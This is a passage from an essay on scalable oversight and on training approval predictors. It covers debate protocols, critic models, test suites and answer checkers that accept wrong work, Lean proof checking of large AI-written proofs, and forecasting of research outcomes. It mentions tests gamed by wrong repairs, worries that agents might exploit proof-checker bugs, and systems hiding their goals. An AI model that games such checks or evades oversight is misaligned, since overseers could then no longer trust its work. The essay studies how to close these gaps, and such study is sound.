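The predictor also has to detect the flaw. If it is given the code but not the critique that changed the engineers' minds, it may score the faulty path check as ordinary code. The company could include the critique, but the predictor would still learn to approve any flaws the assisted engineers miss, and training agents on its scores would favour those flaws. Iterated amplification keeps retraining its human predictor because the answers people see keep changing, and an approval predictor would need fresh labels for a similar reason.

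The other arrangement uses the predictor to decide which artifacts get better-equipped review. Choosing those with the lowest predicted approval works badly. In the example of 5,000 daily changes, engineers would reject 380 and wrongly approve 20. If the company can run 250 debates a day and uses them on the changes with the lowest scores, it will mostly debate changes that engineers would have rejected anyway, while the 20 wrongly approved changes go into the product.

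A better rule would look for changes on which the method is likely to alter the verdict. With one predictor for quick verdicts and one for assisted verdicts, the company could choose the changes with the largest difference

d(x) = p_quick(x) − p_assisted(x).

The faulty path check would rank high if the second predictor had learned to recognise it. McAleese and colleagues tried something similar by prioritising answers where the critic's reward model had scored its comment highly. This raised the chance of catching a real problem and reduced false alarms.

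Either rule will miss a flaw that the models do not detect. To find such flaws, the company has to hold some of its debates on randomly chosen changes. A random 250 of the 5,000 changes would include, on average, one of the day's 20 false approvals, and the debate would still have to expose the flaw.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The opponent wins the debate about the path check because it can name a path that gets through. Suppose instead that the defender supports a program with a 1,000-step argument containing one false step, which neither model can identify. The opponent may be confident that the program is faulty and still lose, because any step it attacks will almost certainly be true.

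*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses this "obfuscated arguments problem", which had arisen unintentionally in experiments by 2020. One earlier solution required the defender to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. For a large program, that would mean explaining in advance how and why every part works.

In their own method, the opponent never has to locate the false step. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into parts, and the opponent, called the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true. The prover must then choose one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part.

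Suppose, as a simplification, that the estimator gives each of the 1,000 steps a 99.9% probability of being correct, and that errors in the steps are independent. The probability that the whole argument holds is then 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, which is too low to approve the program. To win, the prover would have to show that a particular estimate is wrong, which it cannot do reliably if it cannot locate the flaw either.

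Some good arguments also fail. If the estimator had given each step a probability of 99.99%, the whole argument would have come out at 90%. The method rejects a conclusion that depends this heavily on tiny differences, even when it is correct. An honest prover can be sure of winning only with a stable argument, one in which small changes in the probabilities of the parts make little difference to the probability of the whole. The case for a program with many overlapping tests can be stable because it does not rest on any one test, but a long chain of reasoning in which every step is essential may not be.

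Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with a comparable amount of computing, even if the argument is unstable. This reply to the objection protects against false approvals, but it also means rejecting some sound work. The result is theoretical and assumes that human judgement on the smallest questions is correct. An earlier version of the paper circulated with a definition of stability that made the main theorem wrong, and three members of the team later found and corrected the error.

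### Helpers with the same blind spots

A critic trained on reviewers' judgements may miss the same problems they do. Saunders and colleagues trained their critic on data from the same group of people it later helped. CriticGPT was trained on contractors' ratings, and McAleese and colleagues warn that contractors may struggle to check comments that make obscure claims. Training on these ratings could therefore discourage the accurate comments that reviewers most need.

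How much a critic adds depends on how many flaws it finds that reviewers would miss. Suppose reviewers alone find half of all serious flaws, a critic also finds half, and reviewers accept every correct comment. If the two miss flaws independently, together they find 75%. If the critic finds 90% of the flaws that reviewers would have found and 10% of the others, together they find only 55%. The critic finds half of the flaws in both cases, so a company that measures only that share won't learn how much the critic adds.

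Critics are still useful despite this objection, because confirming a bug is often much easier than finding it. Many engineers who would never think of /safedir_old can see at once that it breaks the check. People in the experiment by Saunders and colleagues found more planted flaws with the critic's help, even though the critic had learned from their own group. If somebody knows enough to plant bugs that typical reviewers overlook, developers can also reward a critic for finding them. When nobody can plant or confirm a flaw, it is hard to test the critic's independence or use its comments.

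### Judgement calls and correlated evidence

Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting up a task can help, but doubt that existing methods can handle the hardest parts of alignment research. They are mainly concerned about the overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely a new AI system is to be secretly pursuing its own goals.

Existing methods for splitting up a task assume that a person can answer each of the smallest questions clearly and correctly. A person can do this when asked whether a path starts with "/safedir", but not when asked whether an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model is relevant to a much larger system, which experts may disagree about. Bowkis and colleagues grant that splitting is still useful if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but say that nobody knows how far this is true of alignment research. Researchers could test this by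 giving non-experts tasks from a field where experts can supply the right answers. If splitting fails there, it is unlikely to work on tasks that experts can't judge.

Even correct answers to the parts can lead to a wrong conclusion if people combine them badly. Debate typically treats a claim as a chain of deductions, so combining the parts is simple. A safety assessment combines many uncertain findings, which may share assumptions, and checking pairs of findings for linked errors is not enough. Suppose three studies each have an even chance of being wrong, and learning whether one is wrong does not change the odds for either of the others. If the three were fully independent, all of them would be wrong one time in eight. But if either exactly one study is wrong or all three are, and these four cases are equally likely, all three are wrong one time in four.

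Reviewers could keep the problem manageable by relying on a few key studies, but if an agent selects the studies, they have to trust its selection. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent carry out a few new studies that capture the findings of a large body of research. Developers would score these studies by how well another agent could use them to predict the original conclusions. People would have less to read, but they would still have to judge whether the original research supported its conclusions.

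This objection is much weaker for ordinary code, where many disputes end in something a person can run. It matters most for an approval predictor whose verdicts cover whole research programmes. Training the predictor on debated verdicts would teach it to reproduce any mistakes the judges make when combining the evidence.

### Use at AI companies

Bodkin and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that no leading AI company has been documented using scalable oversight protocols in production. This claim comes from a single sentence in a review of earlier work, not from a survey, and companies may use methods they have not described publicly.

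Whether the statement is true also depends on how broadly scalable oversight is defined. The same paper describes a development process at Anthropic that relies on automatic reviews, with people stepping in only for exceptions. These reviews are much like machine-written critiques, so the statement would be false under a broad definition. But scalable oversight is meant to improve a person's verdict, and people may never judge most of the changes in such a process.

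The statement is more plausible for debate. Khan, Kenton, Engels and their colleagues all tested debate on questions with known answers, and none of their experiments recorded engineers judging debates about real code. A company that wanted to train an approval predictor on verdicts reached after debates would probably have to collect them itself.

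## Tests, proofs and outcomes that do not depend on reviewers

Better-equipped reviewers miss fewer flaws, but a predictor trained on their verdicts still learns to predict only what people conclude about the work. A company can get labels that don't depend on reviewers by running tests on the work, having a program check a formal proof, or waiting to see what happens in use.

Developers can use three methods that do not depend on a reviewer's opinion to check whether a routine correctly sorts a list of numbers. A test runs the routine on 3, 1, 2 and passes it if the result is 1, 2, 3. A formal proof establishes that the routine sorts every possible list, and a program checks each step of the proof. Developers can also release the routine and record any problems, such as missing entries reported by a customer.

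Premise 1, that the training signal is reviewers' verdicts, is false for all three methods. Premise 2 is still true because reviewers still miss flaws, but the labels now depend on what the checks miss. A test misses any fault that its inputs do not trigger. A proof checker misses very few faulty steps but does not check whether the theorem is the one people wanted. A record of outcomes misses failures that have not happened yet. A model trained on such labels will learn these gaps, so premise 3 still holds, with the check in place of the reviewers.

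Premise 4, that advanced work has more of the flaws that reviewers miss, matters least for proofs, because an argument that people cannot follow is no harder for a proof checker to verify. Tests have the same advantage when the right answer is easy to recognise, as with a sorted list. But somebody has to choose the inputs, and an advanced program may fail on inputs that nobody thought to test. Outcomes that appear soon enough can reveal faults that nobody foresaw.

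Prediction is useful when a check takes a week of computing or a year of waiting. If a check is quick and needs little computing, the company can run it on every artifact and doesn't need a predictor.

### How often tests and answer checkers are wrong

Test suites mostly err by accepting wrong programs. One study that Gupta and Joshi reviewed expanded the tests in HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, 80-fold, and models' measured success rates fell by up to 28.9%. Another ran an automated attacker on SWE-bench Verified, in which models repair real bugs in open-source software. The attacker found a repair that passed the tests but was known to be wrong on 28.5% of the sampled tasks, and on 18.4% of the sampled tasks it needed only one attempt. An honest programmer, who is not searching for these gaps, would hit them less often.

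Zhang points out that a weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time, so running it again does not help. Before training, he sampled 16 programs per task and counted those that passed the original suite of about three tests but failed the extended one. This count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the amount of reward later given by mistake on each task. A company can therefore find its weakest tests with little compute, if it has a stronger suite to compare them with.

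A language model that writes the extra tests may just replace one error with another. In the SWE-bench study, 61.9% of the tests that models wrote to close the gaps were defective and rejected the known correct repair.

Answer checkers, by contrast, tend to reject correct answers. They compare a model's final answer with a stored one, and a crude checker will reject 0.5 if the stored answer is 1/2. Gupta and Joshi report that at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accept on mathematics problems are right. But the checkers accept only 86–93% of right answers on those problems, and 35–58% on general science questions. In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct.

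The results of automatic mathematics checkers depend heavily on their settings. In one audit, four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of answers, although every answer was mathematically identical to the right one. One checker also accepted wrong answers that were off by one when the right answer was 10,000 or more.

### What a proof checker certifies

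Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows, by fixed rules, from definitions, axioms and earlier results. The kernel cannot check whether the statement matches what its writer meant.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, illustrates the difference with Fermat's Last Theorem. Someone might write that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3,

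aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

This looks right, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the line as a well-formed statement even though it is false. Anyone who tried to prove it would discover the mistake, because no valid proof exists.

A slip that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous. If the author had required n to be at least 3 and at most 2, no number would qualify, and the theorem would be vacuously true and worthless. Program specifications can have the same flaw. A routine that always returns an empty list satisfies the specification "the output is in ascending order", so the specification also has to require that the output contain the same entries as the input. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal mathematics benchmarks that reported 4,833 problems, including vacuous statements and others that nobody could prove.

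OpenAI's October 2026 release shows how much can depend on what the code covers. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 mathematics problems, then withdrew three because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. According to the same article, OpenAI also revised 14 others, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to a corrected citation.

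About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, and Xena notes that the three withdrawn papers had none. This is weak evidence for Lean's value, because one mistake caused all three withdrawals and more than half of the papers had no code. A better reason for confidence in Lean is that its kernel would have rejected the faulty step if someone had written it in Lean.

However, Lean code does not always check a paper's main theorem, and for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code does not state it. One of these papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an open question since 1960. Its code proves Corollary 5.4, an impressive result in itself, but the main theorem has not been checked in Lean, and OpenAI had not claimed that it had.

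### An error that lasted forty years

The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how company staff directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the whole proof in Lean, producing 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days.

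The work exposed errors in the published articles. Most were minor, such as misprints and missing hypotheses, but 34 departures from the published record were more serious. The largest concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the results the classification depends on. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, dates the flawed proof to 1986 and reports that one of its key claims is false for the group PSL₂(49). The theorem is true, and the team proved it another way using a new result.

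This is a clear example of premise 2. Specialists had accepted the argument for forty years, so a predictor trained on their verdicts would have learned to approve it. Because the theorem was true, nothing that depended on it would have failed and exposed the mistake. The kernel does not take an argument's reputation into account, and it could not accept this one.

People still have to check that the Lean statement correctly expresses the classification. According to Xena, the file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. Because the checker verifies the proof, people have to read only about one line for every 7,700 in the proof. But Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 that belong to no infinite family. The objection to predicted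 approval applies to those 5,600 lines as much as it did to the whole proof.

Xena considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. A garbled definition would probably leave some group off the list, and then no valid proof could exist. This argument is weaker for a definition that is too broad, because adding groups to the list makes the theorem easier to prove.

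### Seventeen million lines in a day

The statement was much less of a problem for the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of a function connected with prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of 17 million lines. Someone checking a thousand lines an hour would need 17,000 hours, or more than eight working years.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly Mathlib's statement, and several proof checkers accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one of these checkers, written separately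 from Lean's own kernel, took less than half an hour.

So premise 4 did not prevent anyone from screening this artifact. No reviewer had read the proof, and none needed to. Mathematicians will want to understand its ideas, but its soundness doesn't depend on their understanding.

The checkers can have bugs too. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that during 2026 AI models became very good at finding such bugs, and people began to worry that an agent might exploit one instead of proving its theorem. He has not seen an agent do this without being asked. Lean's developers encouraged people to write more checkers, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others, and there are now 36. Breitner wrote one that comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a false statement.

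### Learning from results

Most artifacts cannot be verified by a proof. A training recipe, for example, needs an experiment. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of AI systems' research judgement, explains that predictions are useful here because a researcher who can predict a result accurately can skip that experiment and use the computing for one whose result is uncertain.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of research ideas from published papers, each labeled with the idea that had done better on a set of benchmarks. Combined with a tool that searched for relevant earlier papers, the trained model picked the better idea in 77% of 1,585 later pairs. Without the training, GPT-4.1 was right about half the time, even with the same tool.

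For a human comparison, they recruited 25 natural language processing researchers. Five who knew the topic judged each of 45 pairs, taking about nine minutes per pair.

| Source of the prediction | Accuracy on the 45 pairs |
|---|---|
| System trained on outcomes | 64.4% |
| Best researcher on each topic, chosen afterwards | 60.0% |
| Majority of five researchers | 48.9% |

A predictor that matched every majority verdict would therefore have been right on 22 of the 45 pairs, no better than chance. More verdicts from the same people would not have changed that.

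The comparison is small, though. The system beat the majority by seven pairs, and it did noticeably worse here than on the full test set. It is also unclear whether the researchers shared a mistaken view or had little idea. Individual answers agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, which is not far above the 69% expected if five people answered by tossing coins.

Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 35 unpublished ideas whose results it could not have seen. It reached 63.6% accuracy. Adding the name of a famous laboratory to the losing idea did not mislead it much.

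In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) used benchmark results to train a small model, with 8 billion parameters, to predict which of two research ideas would do better. It was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, which had no such training. A version that explained its choices was right 71.35% of the time.

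The advantage of training on outcomes is clearest for flaw C, which reviewers object to no more often than to sound work. A model trained on verdicts gives both the same score, whereas one trained on outcomes estimates the share of similar artifacts that work. If every change with flaw C later corrupts data, the second model should score those changes near 0 and sound ones near 1, provided its inputs distinguish the two. Only the outcomes show that flaw C does harm. Goldberg's formula built from real diagnoses outperformed his models of psychologists for the same reason.

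### When prediction falls short of the experiment

Results from the natural sciences are mixed. In *BrainBench*, a 2024 test, language models and human experts predicted the results of neuroscience studies. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) reports that the models did better than the experts and improved with further training on the neuroscience literature. The models were also right more often when they were confident.

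*SciPredict* (2026) is less encouraging. Models predicted 14–26% of experimental results correctly, and experts about 20%. But experts were right 80% of the time on questions they rated most predictable and 5% on those they thought nobody could predict, while the models could not tell which of their predictions were reliable. For screening, this ability may matter more than average accuracy, because researchers can run real experiments in the cases where a prediction is likely to be a guess.

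The more recent *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents far more resources: up to eight hours, web access and a powerful processor. It set 116 tasks based on laboratory experiments, such as ranking 13 versions of a chemical reaction by how much product each yields. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one averages 0. The best agent scored 0.478 on the 100 public tasks. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra took nearly five times as long, with no detectable improvement.

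The agents' rankings had an average correlation of 0.52 with one another but only 0.33 with the measurements. The agents seem to have relied on the same rules of thumb, so a company that treated their agreement as confirmation would often be misled. However, they had not been trained on the outcomes of similar experiments, so their scores don't set a limit on what such training could achieve. Tu and colleagues had also chosen most of the public tasks partly for their difficulty.

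### Failures that come late or never appear in the record

Waiting for outcomes is a poor way to detect flaws that rarely cause failures. If a flaw causes a failure once in a million uses on average, there is a 37% chance that the first million uses will produce no failures. It takes about three million uses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Slow failures are a problem even when they are certain to happen. Suppose reviewers wrongly approve 80 changes a day, as in the earlier example with more capable agents, and the flaws take 90 days to cause incidents. By the time the first label arrives, 7,200 flawed changes will be in the product. If the company counts a change as sound after 30 days without an incident, all of these will enter the training data as successes. The model will then learn to approve such changes, just as it would from a reviewer's mistake.

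The record also lacks outcomes for work that a company never released. If reviewers reject everything in an unfamiliar style, no outcome can show that the style was fine. The company could run some rejected changes in a test environment to find out. Published research has a similar bias, since researchers seldom write up ideas that failed, so models trained on papers have few examples of them.

Tests and formal specifications cover only what someone thought to include, so they miss flaws that reviewers also didn't think of. The website feature that wrote users' passwords to a log could pass every test of registration, because those tests would check only whether the account existed. Once someone knows about the flaw, they can write a test for it in a few minutes, and that test will catch it in every later change.

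A correct measurement can also mislead. Repeating the experiment with the medical scans would give the same inflated accuracy, so it would not reveal the leakage. Somebody had to notice that the team had tested the model on patients who were also in its training data.

### Six artifacts compared

These limits affect some kinds of work far more than others. The table orders artifacts by how completely tests, proofs and outcomes can settle whether they are sound, from most to least. The order is a judgement, and a particular artifact could easily belong a row higher or lower.

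| Artifact | What such checks can settle | What people must still judge | How much is settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting routine | Whether it returns the same entries in order, for every input | Whether it is fast enough for its purpose | Nearly everything |
| Proof | Whether every step follows | Whether the formal statement says what the author meant | Nearly everything, once the whole proof is in Lean |
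| Training recipe | Whether it beats the old recipe on chosen measures | Whether those measures matter and the gain will hold for larger models | Much of it |
| Security patch | Whether it stops the known attack and leaves other functions working | Which other attacks are possible | Some of it |
| Benchmark | Whether the stored answers are right and the scoring works | Whether the score reflects the ability of interest | A little |
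| Safety assessment | Whether its individual experiments can be repeated | Whether they support its conclusion | Very little |

A proof ranks second because the statement it proves can be far longer than the two lines that define sorting. The classification is an extreme case, with 5,600 lines of definitions behind it. The Riemann hypothesis has a short statement, so a proof of it would rank close to the sorting routine.

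A security patch ranks below a training recipe because attackers look for whatever the tests left out. A test can confirm that the /safedir function now blocks the known path, but not that links to other directories are safe. A proof could cover every path, but only within a model of the file system, and an attacker can use anything the model omits.

Other work relies on benchmarks as ground truth, so their flaws spread to it. Gupta and Joshi report errors in 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions and in 62% of a sample from a test of database queries. Running the solutions or solving the problems again can expose errors like these, but it can't show whether a model that scores well on short programming puzzles can maintain a large system. An outcome study could help by comparing scores with performance on real projects, though people would have to decide which projects count and what good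 performance means.

Safety assessments are the hardest to check against outcomes because the most informative outcome is the harm they were supposed to rule out. Developers can wait for a training run to finish, but they can't responsibly deploy a system to find out whether it has been hiding its goals. They can instead deliberately give a small model a hidden goal and test whether their methods detect it. The result of that experiment is clear, but Bowkis and colleagues warned that experts may disagree about what it implies for a much larger system.
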